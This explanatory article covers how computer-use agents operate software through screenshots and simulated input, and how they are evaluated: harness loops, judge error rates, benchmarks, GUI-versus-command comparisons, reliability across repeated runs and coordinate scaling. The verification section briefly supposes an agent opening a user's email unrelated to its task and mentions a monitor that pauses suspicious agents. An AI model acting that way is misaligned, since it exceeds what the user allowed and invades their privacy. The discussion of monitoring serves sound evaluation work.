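# Driving computer-use agents with simulated mouse and keyboard, and judging them from screen recordings

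## How an agent operates a computer through its screen

A computer-use agent is an AI model, together with the program that runs it, that operates software by looking at the screen and sending mouse and keyboard input. A user gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as to book a table or correct a figure in a spreadsheet. The agent carries out the instruction through the application's graphical user interface (GUI), which consists of its windows, menus and buttons. The usual alternative is an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that an application's developers provide for other programs to call. Many applications have no API, or one that covers only some of their functions, but nearly all software written for people can be used through a screen. Some researchers, such as Sager, Meyer and colleagues in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, also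 include agents that read a web page's underlying code or write scripts to control it.

Automatic control of GUIs is much older than these models. Software testers have used it since the early 1990s, according to *Visual GUI testing in practice* (2020), and later testing tools use image recognition to find where to click. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (2024) lists many early programs, including jRapture (2000), which recorded a user's input to a Java program and replayed it exactly. Businesses adopted a similar technique, robotic process automation, in which scripts carry out routine office procedures. On the web, these scripts need frequent reconfiguring because page layouts change, which *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) gives as one reason for the interest in agents. Meanwhile, academic researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning (trial and error with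 a reward for success), typically in small artificial environments. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes how poorly the results carried over to unfamiliar layouts. From 2023, researchers could instead start from large models that accept both text and images. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use* (2024) announced a public test version of this ability on 22 October 2024. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) presented the model behind Operator, a web agent released on 23 January 2025.

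### Once round the loop

Suppose a file called budget.xlsx is open in LibreOffice Calc, a free spreadsheet program, and cell B7 contains 1,200. The agent's task is to change B7 to 1,450 and save the file.

A program called the harness connects the model to the computer. It takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the instruction. The model outputs a request for an action, such as a left click at (212, 318), measured in pixels from the top left corner of the image. The harness carries out the click and sends back a new screenshot. This one shows that cell B7 is selected, so the model outputs a request to type the new figure.

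Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, its current developer documentation, calls this cycle the "agent loop". The loop ends when the model answers in text without requesting another action, or when the harness reaches its limit on the number of rounds, which is ten in the sample code. OpenAI's account of the same cycle specifies that the model writes out its reasoning between receiving a screenshot and choosing an action, taking earlier screenshots and actions into account.

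Pointing at the right pixel was itself difficult. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains that the model has to work out how far to move the cursor vertically and horizontally, and calls training it to count pixels accurately "critical". On the day of the release, Willison (2024) noted in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* that earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could describe a screenshot but could not reliably give the coordinates of a point in it.

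The loop lets the model check its work but does not require it to. Anthropic warns that its model Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking the result. The company suggests telling the model to take a screenshot after each step and state whether the step worked.

### The parts, and the information each one has

In most tests the applications run on a virtual machine, a computer that software simulates inside another computer. This protects the real computer from the agent's mistakes and makes runs repeatable. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used set of computer tasks, starts each task from a snapshot, a stored copy of a machine's complete state, and then opens any files and windows the task requires. Anthropic's reference version uses a container, a lighter form of isolation, with a virtual display in place of a physical monitor.

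The model has no direct connection to the application or the virtual machine. It has only the instruction, the screenshots, its own earlier requests and any short text messages the harness returns. The harness has an exact list of the inputs it sent and can record when it sent them, but an entry such as "click at (212, 318)" does not show that a button was there. The application has the working copy of the document in memory, and the virtual machine has the files on disk and all the other running programs.

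The action log, the application's working copy and the file on disk can disagree. In the spreadsheet task, when the agent presses Ctrl+S on an Excel file, Calc by default asks whether to keep the Excel format. At that point the harness's action log contains a save command and Calc's working copy has 1,450 in B7, but the file on disk still has 1,200. The model can detect the problem only from the dialog box in the screenshot, and if it stops there, the task fails.

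Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, divide the system slightly differently, into the model, the harness, the environment (the machine and its applications), and the user or institution that delegates the task. They argue that any reported result should be attributed to the whole configuration, because changing the available commands or the way feedback is presented can change the outcome even when the model stays the same. A success rate reported with a model's name but no description of the harness is therefore hard to interpret.

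### Writing down a run

The full record of a run is its trajectory. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, write it as

τ = (s0, a1, s1, a2, …, aT, sT)

where each s is a frame (one still image of the screen), each a is an action, and T is the number of actions. There is always one more frame than there are actions, because s0 shows the screen before the agent has done anything. A successful run of the spreadsheet task might look like this:

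| Action | Frame that follows |
|---|---|
| (none) | s0: the spreadsheet, with 1,200 in B7 |
| a1: click on B7 | s1: B7 selected |
| a2: type 1450 | s2: the new figure in the cell, still in editing mode |
| a3: press Enter | s3: 1,450 in B7 |
| a4: press Ctrl+S | s4: the question about the file format |
| a5: click the button that keeps the Excel format | s5: the spreadsheet, with no dialog |

Real records are often less regular. Anthropic's current tool lets the model request several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and then a screenshot. The harness carries them out in order, and the record has no frames from between the actions unless the harness takes extra screenshots. If the model in the spreadsheet run sent a1 to a4 as one batch, the record would jump from s0 to s4.

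A more basic limitation is that a frame shows only part of the machine's state. Sager and colleagues give the example of a screenshot that shows only the foreground application, while the state includes every running process. Xie and colleagues formalize this by treating a task as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the next state depends on the present state and the action, but the agent receives only a partial view of the state. If m is the machine's full state, then m2 follows from m1 and a2, and s2 is a picture of part of m2. The letter s means different things in different papers; both of these papers use it for the state and use o for what the agent observes.

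Many different states can produce the same frame, or nearly the same one. Calc looks almost identical whether the 1,450 in B7 is saved or unsaved; the main difference is a small icon. Changing a figure on another sheet of the same file doesn't change the frame at all, and neither does running a second program in the background. The model also sees only a series of still frames, which Anthropic compares to a flipbook, so it can miss a brief notification that appears and disappears between two of them.

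For this reason, OSWorld scores a spreadsheet task by checking the finished file rather than the screen. After the run, its software fetches the file from the virtual machine, and a script written for that task examines the contents. This is a state check, a test that reads files, databases or settings to find out what a run changed.

### Was the task done, and did anything improper happen?

Someone with the record of a run can check whether the agent accomplished the task (verification) and whether it did anything harmful or unrequested (monitoring). An agent can pass either check and fail the other. One that stops at Calc's format prompt has failed the task but done no harm. Another might change B7 and save the file correctly, but along the way open the user's email and read a message unrelated to the budget.

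Judging whether a task succeeded can overlap with judging whether the agent caused side effects. Rosset and colleagues define success by asking, "would a reasonable user consider the task done?" They assume that a user who wanted a product and also received an unrequested warranty would say no, so a serious side effect usually counts as a task failure. Their verifier still checks for side effects in a separate pass, because criteria drawn from the instruction cannot cover everything an agent might do beyond it. The email example also shows the need for a separate check, since reading a message may not affect the requested result.

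A monitor can also work during the run, whereas the final result can only be judged after the run ends. OpenAI gave Operator an additional model that monitored the screen and could pause the agent if suspicious content appeared.

### Measuring how often a judge is wrong

A verifier is any procedure that decides whether a run accomplished its task. It may be a script, a person, or an AI model (a model judge). Researchers evaluate a judge by comparing its verdicts with a more trustworthy reference, such as a state check or careful human labels.

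Suppose an agent attempts the spreadsheet task ten times. A script reads the saved file after each run and marks six runs as successes and four as failures. A model judge separately grades the same runs from their frames.

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Run failed | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that the judge passes, here 1 of 4, or 25%. The false negative rate is the share of successful runs that it rejects, here 1 of 6, or about 17%. Their relative importance depends on how the judge is used. If developers train an agent on the runs that a judge passes, false positives reward the agent for failing.

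The judge and the script agree on eight of ten runs, but some agreement would occur by chance. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a teaching guide, gives the example of an observer who always answers "no" without looking at anything. This observer agrees 80% of the time with a colleague who answers "no" in 80 cases out of 100.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

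κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Chance agreement is what we would expect if each rater gave verdicts at random but kept their own overall proportions of passes and rejections. In the example, the script and the judge each pass 60% of the runs. By chance, they would both pass a run with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both reject it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the chance agreement, p_e, is 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, suggest reading kappa in terms of disagreement, which many people find easier. The judge disagrees with the script on 20% of runs, compared with the 48% expected by chance, so about 42% of the expected disagreement remains.

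On a common scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are labelled "moderate". The York guide reproduces this scale with the caution that it is only a guide. Ten runs are far too few to support even that label, because the York guide's formula gives a standard error of about 0.26, and the formula is unreliable for so small a sample.

Kappa also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If this judge's two error rates stayed the same but the agent succeeded in 90% of runs instead of 60%, observed agreement would rise slightly, to 82.5%, while kappa would fall to about 0.38. Kappas from different sets of tasks are therefore not directly comparable, and it helps to report the error rates alongside them.

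The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of passes that are wrong. In the ten runs, the false positive rate is 1 in 4 and the share of wrong passes is 1 in 6. Rosset and colleagues confuse the two when they re-examine 30 runs that human annotators had labelled successful in an earlier collection, AgentRewardBench. They reject 8 and report a false positive rate of about 0.27, but 8 out of 30 is the share of passes that were wrong. The two can differ widely when an agent rarely succeeds. If only 10 of 100 runs succeed, a judge with the error rates above will pass about 8 of the successes and about 22 of the 90 failures, so nearly three in four of the runs it passes are failures.

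## Why test through the screen, and what the comparison with other interfaces shows

The main argument for testing agents through the screen is that the same inputs and the same kind of observation work for every application that has a window, including applications with no API. The model receives a picture of the window and requests clicks and key presses, so the harness that carried out the spreadsheet task could also rename a track in an audio editor or fill in a form on a hospital's website without any change to its code. Results are also easier to compare across programs. If a tester had to connect the agent to each program through a different API, a low score on one program might come from a poor integration rather than a weak agent.

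In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) extended this argument beyond office software. They entered four competitions in which a program has to navigate to a described place, or mark particular objects in a 3D scan or a video. For each competition they wrote an application with a window and suitable controls, and they used the same agent design in all four without tuning. Their entries finished first, second, third and sixth.

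*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, a fixed set of 1,000 test tasks in 33 ordinary desktop applications. The researchers ran eight models on it through the same loop of screenshots and inputs. To add an agent that works by typed commands, they had to leave out the applications whose tasks did not suit a terminal, which left 14 applications and 343 tasks.

An agent can use the same interface in every application and still perform much better in some than in others. Wei and colleagues compared their OpenComputer results with the scores that developers had published on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected edition of OSWorld. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified and 68.3% on OpenComputer. Two small open models rarely finished the OpenComputer tasks, even though they could click on anything in the new applications. GUI-OWL-1.5-8B fell from 52.3% to 5.7%, and EvoCUA-8B fell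 from 46.1% to 10.9%.

Testing through the screen spares the tester from building a connection to each application for the agent, but checking the application's state afterwards still requires one. Wei and colleagues read the outcome of each run from whatever source was most reliable for that application: saved files, a browser's debugging interface, LibreOffice's scripting interface or a settings database. They needed a separate checking program for every application, each with an average of 17.7 kinds of query. A judge that works only from the recording would avoid this work, but with some loss of accuracy. On 120 runs that people had also graded, the checking programs matched the human verdict 113 times, and a model judge working from the agent's steps and screenshots matched it 95 times.

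### Setting up the same test in many applications

Every run of a task has to start from the same state for results from different programs or agents to be comparable. OpenComputer, like OSWorld, therefore resets the virtual machine for each run, so that a file left over from one agent's run can't help or hinder the next.

The instruction also has to be identical, and its wording can favour one kind of agent. Directions to a particular menu, for example, would be useless to an agent that works by commands and has no menus. For *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took tasks with step-by-step directions and rewrote them to describe only the result. In one rewritten task, the agent starts with an empty project in Audacity, an audio editor, and must create three tracks called Drums, Bass and Synth, in that order, and save the project.

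After the agent stops, a state check decides the result. OpenComputer's tasks have 6.9 checks on average, and a run counts as a success only if all of them pass. Wei and colleagues also report an average reward, which is the share of checks passed:

R = N_pass / N_total

In applications where saving matters, OpenComputer's harness tries to save the open file before checking the result. An agent that edits cell B7 correctly but doesn't save might therefore pass. A tester who considers saving part of the job would have to leave out the automatic save.

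Relying on scripts also affects which tasks enter the benchmark. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks because no script could reliably check every requirement. In the diagram editor draw.io, for example, a script can confirm that an arrow exists but may not detect whether it visibly joins the right two boxes. Success rates on such benchmarks are therefore a weaker measure of how well agents do work whose quality depends on how it looks.

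Finally, a step limit ends runs that are making no progress and caps their cost. The limit is rough because some steps contain more work than others. GPT-5.4 averaged 19.0 steps per task on OpenComputer and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 31.5, partly because GPT-5.4 often combined several inputs in one step. Two models with the same step limit may therefore be able to make quite different numbers of clicks.

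### Screen control against typed commands

The main alternative to the screen in these studies is a command-line interface (CLI), which accepts typed text. A command could put 1,450 into cell B7 and save the file without opening a window. Published scores for screen agents and command agents are hard to compare because the tasks, starting states, checks and permitted actions usually all differ.

Zhou and colleagues removed these differences. They gave both kinds of agent the same 440 tasks in 18 applications, with the same starting states and final checks. Screen agents received screenshots and could use only the mouse and keyboard. Command agents had to make their changes through CLI-Anything, a project that packages applications' functions as commands. Neither kind could edit the files directly or write its own scripts to do the work. The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, passed every check on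 59.1% of tasks, and the best command agent, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding program Codex, did so on 48.2%.

To match tasks across interfaces, the researchers chose only applications for which CLI-Anything already had commands and dropped tasks that made sense in just one interface. The comparison therefore omits the strongest case for using the screen, an application with no commands at all, which limits how far its results generalize.

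The two best agents also used different models. Three models appear on both sides of the test, and for these the gap is much larger:

| Model | Passed by screen | Passed by commands | Seconds per task, screen | Seconds per task, commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 456 | 254 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 346 | 249 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 245 | 209 |

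Even these pairs differ in more than the interface, because the command agents ran inside Codex or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program. The researchers also relied only on prompt instructions to enforce the limits on each agent.

Most of the command agents' trouble came from missing commands. Zhou and colleagues compared the command set with the scripts that check the tasks and found that the commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks. They then had GPT-5.5 extend and repair the commands until they covered every check. With the new commands, the same agent's success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, ten points above the best screen agent's. In note-taking and reference software, it rose from 22.4% to 81.6%.

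The repair used information from the checks, so the researchers describe 69.3% as an upper bound, not a fair baseline. Someone who writes commands for a new application will not know in advance which functions the tests require. Even with complete coverage, the command agent stayed at 35.3% on web tasks, compared with 88.2% for GPT-5.4 working through the screen, and it fell from 64.1% to 56.4% on word-processing tasks.

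The variation between kinds of work is more informative than the averages for the argument from generality. GPT-5.4's success rate through the screen ranged from 42.9% to 88.2% across the 12 categories. The GPT-5.5 command agent, with the original commands, ranged from 9.8% in graphics debugging to 100% in game development. Success rates varied less through the screen, but the commands worked very well where someone had built the right ones.

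Screen agents also had difficulties. One task was to make a four-page diagram with named pages, labelled shapes and connecting lines. Command agents created these items directly, but screen agents had to draw them one at a time and ran out of steps with much of the diagram missing. In a sample of 80 failed screen runs, the researchers attributed 61.3% to mistakes in carrying out a sequence of operations, such as skipping a confirmation or stopping early, and the rest to failures to find the right control.

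Zhou and colleagues tested whether written directions help by giving GPT-5.4 the menu paths and the order of the actions for 176 tasks. The average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds, but the success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one additional task. Knowing the procedure evidently made the agent faster but not much better at carrying it out.

The screen had a smaller lead in OpenComputer's comparison on 343 tasks, where the command agent could also use Bash (a standard command language) and write Python programs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the command agent succeeded on 67.2% of tasks in an average of 141 seconds. Through the screen, the same model succeeded on 73.0% in 622 seconds, and GPT-5.4 on 75.2% in 288 seconds. For Sonnet, the screen's lead was about 6 points, compared with 24 in the test by Zhou and colleagues, which banned scripts. The freedom to write scripts probably explains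 part of this difference, but OpenComputer also selected applications that suited commands. The times depend heavily on the set-up as well. Sonnet took 622 seconds per task through the screen in OpenComputer and 245 in the test by Zhou and colleagues. A later section covers the reasons for slow runs.

If coverage is the main problem, the gap should shrink when both interfaces offer the same functions. Aggarwal and Welleck tested this in November 2026 with the applications they had written for the four competitions. They gave the agent either a window or a text API for the same operations, with the same model and inputs. The results were within four points of each other, and the screen did better in two of the four competitions. The largest difference was in a task where the agent finds a place by talking to a guide, with 67.4% for the API and 63.4% for the screen. This supports the coverage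 explanation, but the researchers designed these applications for an agent to use, and commercial software with crowded menus may be harder to operate.

An agent can use more than one interface. In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran models on 244 OSWorld tasks, first through the screen alone and then with commands as well. Five models that the team had not trained to combine the two gained 0.8 to 3.3 points. GPT-5.5, the strongest, rose from 66.8% to 68.0%. The team's own small model, trained on nearly 5,000 recorded runs that mixed clicks and commands, rose from 23.4% to 40.2%.

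That gain of 16.8 points depended partly on familiarity with the applications. The training runs came from 16 applications, eight of them from OSWorld. On OSWorld's LibreOffice Writer tasks, the untrained model succeeded 34.8% of the time, a version trained only on the eight other applications 39.1%, and one trained on all 16 52.2%. Skill with one program's commands seems to carry over only partly to other programs, which favours an interface that stays the same across programs.

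The results most favourable to commands come from phones. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, connected coding agents to Android phones through the Android Debug Bridge, a developer's tool that accepts typed commands. On 45 types of task, the command agents succeeded in 60.7% to 68.9% of runs and the screen agents in 22.2% to 33.3%. The researchers had selected these tasks to show what commands do well, such as deleting every file of one type or finding out whether anyone sent a text message during yesterday's meetings. The tasks are not contrived, since three people rated how realistic they were, but they are not a representative sample of phone use.

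On two standard sets of phone tasks, the best command agent had a much smaller lead over the best screen agent the team ran, scoring 71.8% to 69.3% on AndroidWorld and 51.9% to 43.2% on MobileWorld. Even these leads may be partly due to the models, since the command agents used large commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.7, while the screen agents used open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The team also used a language model to help work out which tasks could be solved with commands at all. They found no solution for 13 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks and 16 of MobileWorld's 117, mostly because the tasks involved photographs, drawing or audio recording.

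The choice of interface therefore depends on what the tester wants to learn. To measure how quickly an agent can process a thousand files, a tester should let it use commands. The screen is a good choice for comparing the agent's behaviour across many programs, or for testing it in a program that has no commands, if slower runs are acceptable. An agent that scores poorly through the screen may still be able to do the job by other means.

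### Repeating the run

An agent that succeeds at a task once may fail at the same task the next time. Suppose its chance of success is 80% on each run and the runs are independent. The chance that five runs all succeed is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

or about 33%. The chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.2⁵, which is more than 99.9%. A developer with this agent could almost always produce a recording of a successful run, while a user who needed the task done every day for a week would probably be disappointed.

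In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on GPT-5 attempt each OSWorld task ten times. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% on all ten attempts. So on roughly four tasks in ten, whether a single run succeeded was partly luck.

Their measure, pass^k, estimates the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed. For a task with c successes in n runs, it is the number of ways to choose k successful runs, divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs:

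C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, there are ten possible pairs of runs, and six of them contain only successes. The estimated chance of two successes in a row is therefore 60%. The researchers average this figure over all tasks.

Multiplying a benchmark's average score by itself does not reliably predict how often an agent will succeed on every run of a task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70.2% of single runs. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded three times in three runs on about 0.702³, or 35%, of tasks. The measured share was 61.2%, because the model solves many tasks nearly every time and others almost never. An agent that always solves 80 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 20 has an average of 80%, and it also succeeds five times in five runs on 80% of tasks. A tester cannot distinguish this agent from the unreliable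 one in the first example by the average alone, and so has to repeat individual tasks.

Randomness in the model's output is an obvious possible cause of inconsistent results between runs. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and the researchers turned this off for three open models. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for two of them, from 12.5% to 18.0% and from 15.2% to 20.5%, and fell for the third, from 22.2% to 16.6%. All three still failed on some tasks that they had solved in another run. Sonnet's share of consistently solved tasks also dropped, from 61.2% to 55.7%, when some of the runs took place on desktops with cosmetic differences.

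Vague instructions were a more consistent cause of unreliable results. The team used the checking scripts to rewrite the tasks so that they stated exactly what would count as success. The GPT-5 agent then solved 57.6% of tasks in all three attempts, up from 45.4%, and Sonnet solved 67.3%, up from 61.2%. So some apparent unreliability comes from an agent interpreting an unclear request in different reasonable ways, only some of which the script accepts. Users' requests are probably at least as vague as the original tasks, so the lower figures may better predict performance in ordinary use.

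### Scores on OSWorld-Verified and OSWorld 2.0

The best agents now complete most of the original OSWorld tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results table as of 7 August 2026, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% with a limit of 100 steps. The model worked through the screen alone and could not run code or read the accessibility tree, the structured list of on-screen elements that a system provides for assistive software. The best entry of any kind, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, scored 90.2%. Fable 5's score comes from one run, so it doesn't show how many tasks the model would complete every time.

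As scores approached the top of the scale, the benchmark's developers produced a harder successor, OSWorld 2.0, with 108 tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that a skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours per task. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), agents average more than 250 steps per task, compared with fewer than 30 in the original, and most tasks require moving information between two or more applications or services.

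Tasks of this length need a finer measure than pass or fail. According to Steel's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, they average about 27 checkpoints each, which scripts test against the final state. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints that an agent reaches. The strict score, also called binary, is the share of tasks on which it reaches all of them. If an agent passes 24 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints, the task counts as 89% in the partial score and as zero in the strict score. The difference matters to users because an expense report with one wrong total may be useless.

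| System | Partial score | Strict score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | Best agent at the benchmark's launch, June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not listed | Only the tasks that work offline, with simulated delays |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | $15.70 per task |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Modified tasks and grading |

The last three rows are from Steel. Because the conditions differ, small differences between rows mean little, and Steel warns against comparing the Fable 5.1 result directly with runs on the official settings. Fable 5.1 reaches more than three quarters of the checkpoints but finishes fewer than half of the tasks, and that gap is much too large to result from the different conditions.

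Scores on the older benchmark's short tasks are also a poor guide to scores on the newer one's long tasks. Wei and colleagues list Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, at 73.1% on OSWorld-Verified and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 72.5%. On OSWorld 2.0, Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists partial scores of 14.4% for Kimi and 35.8% for Sonnet, under the same step limit.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Snorkel AI lists them at 47.5% and 46.9% on Agents' Last Exam V1.1, a benchmark of long professional tasks that Snorkel AI classes under computer use. These tasks differ from OSWorld's, so the figures do not show whether the newer models improve on the scores above.

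### Rebuilding an application from recordings

The argument from generality holds only if the tester can open the application, which is often impossible. Few outside researchers, for instance, have access to hospitals' proprietary record systems, which hold confidential data. Recordings of such software are easier to find, in tutorials and product demonstrations.

*Screen2Bench* (Maheshwari, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that converts up to ten of these recordings into a working copy of the application, with tasks and checks. A script extracts a frame each time the screen changes and reads the text in it. AI agents then write web pages that reproduce the screens, and other agents compare the pages with the original frames and request corrections. Another program clicks through the copy to confirm that every recorded type of screen is reachable.

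The system next writes tasks based on the recorded work, together with a correct sequence of actions for each. In one example, an agent has to decide where to send a rejected insurance claim. The rejection code suggests a medical appeal, but the procedure on the bill does not match the diagnosis, so the claim should go to the staff who review billing codes. The task's script makes several checks on the final state s, each giving 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and multiplies them:

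V(s) = f₁(s) × f₂(s) × … × fₙ(s)

V is 1 only if every check passes. The system replays the correct actions and confirms that V is 1. It then tries wrong versions, such as an incorrect value, a reversed decision or an unfinished run, and confirms that V is 0. A model must judge written notes separately.

The researchers tried this on three simulated healthcare applications with invented patients. For comparison, they gave Claude Code the same recordings and request without the additional system. Both setups used Claude Opus 5.5. In an independent test, 37 of the 40 tasks from Screen2Bench worked properly, compared with 6 of 46 from Claude Code alone. The copies were less complete than the tasks. In the prior authorization application, where staff ask an insurer to approve treatment, the program that clicked through two copies reached 13 of 16 reference screens.

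A recording also shows only what someone happened to do. If nobody in the videos enters an invalid date, the builder has to guess whether the real software would reject it, correct it or accept it. The builder also has to guess at rules that operate behind the screen, such as a limit on who may approve a request. An agent might pass in the copy by doing something the real application would block, or fail because a button that works in the original does nothing in the copy. The researchers acknowledge these gaps, and also that they have tested their scripts on only selected kinds of incorrect run.

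Their measures compare the screens and the quality of the tasks, but not an agent's success rates in the copy and the original. A hospital would need that comparison before relying on the result. Researchers could make it when the original is itself simulated, because they can run the same agent in both. Until someone does, a pass in the copy is evidence that an agent can follow the recorded workflow, and weaker evidence about how it would handle errors or unusual cases in the real software.

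## Sending mouse and keyboard input that lands where it should

The agent operates the application, whether it is the original or a copy, through a small set of basic requests called input primitives. Anthropic's August 2026 toolset has 17, a few of which only observe the screen or pause.

| Primitive | What the model specifies | What else the effect depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Left, right, middle, double and triple click | Optionally a point, and modifier keys such as Shift | The pointer's position, if there is no point |
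| Drag | A start point and an end point, optionally modifier keys | Nothing |
| Move pointer | A point | Nothing |
| Press left button, release left button | Nothing | The pointer's position |
| Report pointer position | Nothing | The pointer's position |
| Scroll | A direction and a number of wheel clicks, optionally a point and modifier keys | The pointer's position, if there is no point |
| Type | Text | The keyboard focus |
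| Press key | A key or combination such as Ctrl+S, optionally up to 100 repeats | The keyboard focus |
| Hold key | A key or combination, and a time of up to 300 seconds | The keyboard focus |
| Wait | A time of up to 300 seconds | Nothing |
| Screenshot | Nothing | Nothing |
| Zoom | Two opposite corners of a rectangle | Nothing |

The keyboard focus is the field or window that receives keystrokes. A request to type "1450" doesn't specify a destination, so its effect depends on what the agent or the application did beforehand. The effect of a click sent without coordinates also depends on earlier actions.

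Scrolling usually moves whatever is under the pointer, which may be a side panel instead of the intended main page. In some applications, scrolling has no effect. Anthropic suggests pressing Page Down in those cases, but that keypress goes to whatever has keyboard focus instead.

The model can use the separate requests for pressing and releasing the mouse button to make drags that the ready-made drag request can't. To draw a curve, for example, it moves the pointer to the start, presses the button, moves through several points and releases the button.

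### How other toolsets differ

OpenAI's computer tool has nine primitives: click, double click, scroll, type, wait, key press, drag, move and screenshot. A right click is a click with a different button specified. A drag can follow a path of many points, so the model can draw a curve in one request. The tool has no zoom, and the model can't press the mouse button in one request and release it in another.

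Google's desktop list also has 17 commands, but they divide the work differently. The model can press a key in one request and release it in a later one, so it can use the mouse while the key is held down. Google measures scrolling in pixels, with a default of 300, while Anthropic measures it in wheel clicks. Google's list has no zoom command. Each request includes a short statement of its purpose, such as clicking a search box to enter a destination, which helps anyone reading the log later.

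The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) lists only eight screen actions for Alibaba's agent across phones, browsers and desktops. Right click is not among them, but the agent can also run shell commands.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now recommends having the model write a short program that operates the mouse and keyboard through a library such as PyAutoGUI, which the harness then runs. OpenAI still supports the computer tool. The program can contain loops and conditions, but its clicks need correct screen coordinates, just as clicks requested individually do.

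### One click, from the model to the application

Suppose a display is 2560 pixels wide and 1440 high, and the harness shrinks each screenshot to 1280×720 before sending it. The model finds a search field near the top of a browser window and requests a left click at (640, 60). The click then passes through these steps:

1. The harness reads the type of action and the coordinates, and checks that the point lies inside the screenshot.
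2. It converts the point to the display's own coordinates, which gives (1280, 120).
3. It generates a native input event, much like the one a physical mouse would produce. OpenAI's sample code for Linux uses a small program called xdotool, which moves the pointer, waits for it to arrive, and presses and releases the button.
4. The display server delivers the event to the window under the pointer. In Anthropic's reference version, a program called Xvfb does this for the virtual display.
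5. The browser puts its text cursor in the search field, and the harness returns a short message such as "OK" to the model.

The "OK" means only that the harness carried out the request. The harness would return the same message if the click had landed on an empty part of the page.

Other primitives require several native events. For a Ctrl+click, the harness presses Ctrl, clicks, and releases Ctrl. If an error interrupts this sequence before the release, the computer still treats Ctrl as held, and the next ordinary click becomes a Ctrl+click. OpenAI's sample code therefore releases the keys even after a failure, and does the same with the mouse button during a drag.

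### Converting the coordinates

The conversion multiplies each coordinate by the ratio of the display's size to the image's size:

x_display = x_image × (display width / image width)

y_display = y_image × (display height / image height)

In the example both ratios are 2, so (640, 60) becomes (1280, 120). If the harness omits the conversion, it clicks at (640, 60) on the real display. That point appears at (320, 30) in the model's image, a quarter of the way across the screen instead of halfway. The click might land on a browser tab or a toolbar button.

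This mistake always moves clicks up and to the left, and the error grows with the target's distance from the top left corner. A click meant for (10, 10) in the image lands only 10 display pixels off in each direction, while one meant for (1200, 700) lands 1200 pixels off horizontally and 700 vertically. A developer who tests a harness by clicking an icon in the top left corner could easily overlook the problem, so the bottom right corner is a much better place to test.

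The two ratios differ if resizing changes the image's proportions. Squeezing a 1920×1080 display into 1024×768 gives a ratio of 1.875 horizontally and about 1.41 vertically. A harness that used 1.875 for both would convert a y-coordinate of 700 to about 1312, below the bottom of the screen. Keeping the original proportions is simplest.

Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview avoid part of this difficulty. According to Google's guide, they give positions on a grid from 0 to 999 in each direction, whatever the size of the image. The search field in the example is at about (500, 83) on this grid. The sample code divides by 1,000, multiplies by the size of the display and drops any fraction, which gives (1280, 119). This is one pixel too high, which makes no difference for a search field. The harness doesn't need the size of the image, but it does need to convert the numbers. If it treated them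 as pixels, it would click at (500, 83), far to the left of the field.

On Macs with Retina displays, screenshots have twice as many pixels in each direction as the coordinate system for clicks. If the click coordinates cover 1440×900, the screenshot is 2880×1800. A harness can shrink the screenshot to 1440×900 and use the model's coordinates unchanged. But if it then scales those coordinates by a ratio calculated from the original screenshot, it will double them, and a click meant for the centre of the screen will go to the bottom right corner. Clicks that land too far down and to the right on a Mac are therefore a sign of this error.

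### Resolution limits and small targets

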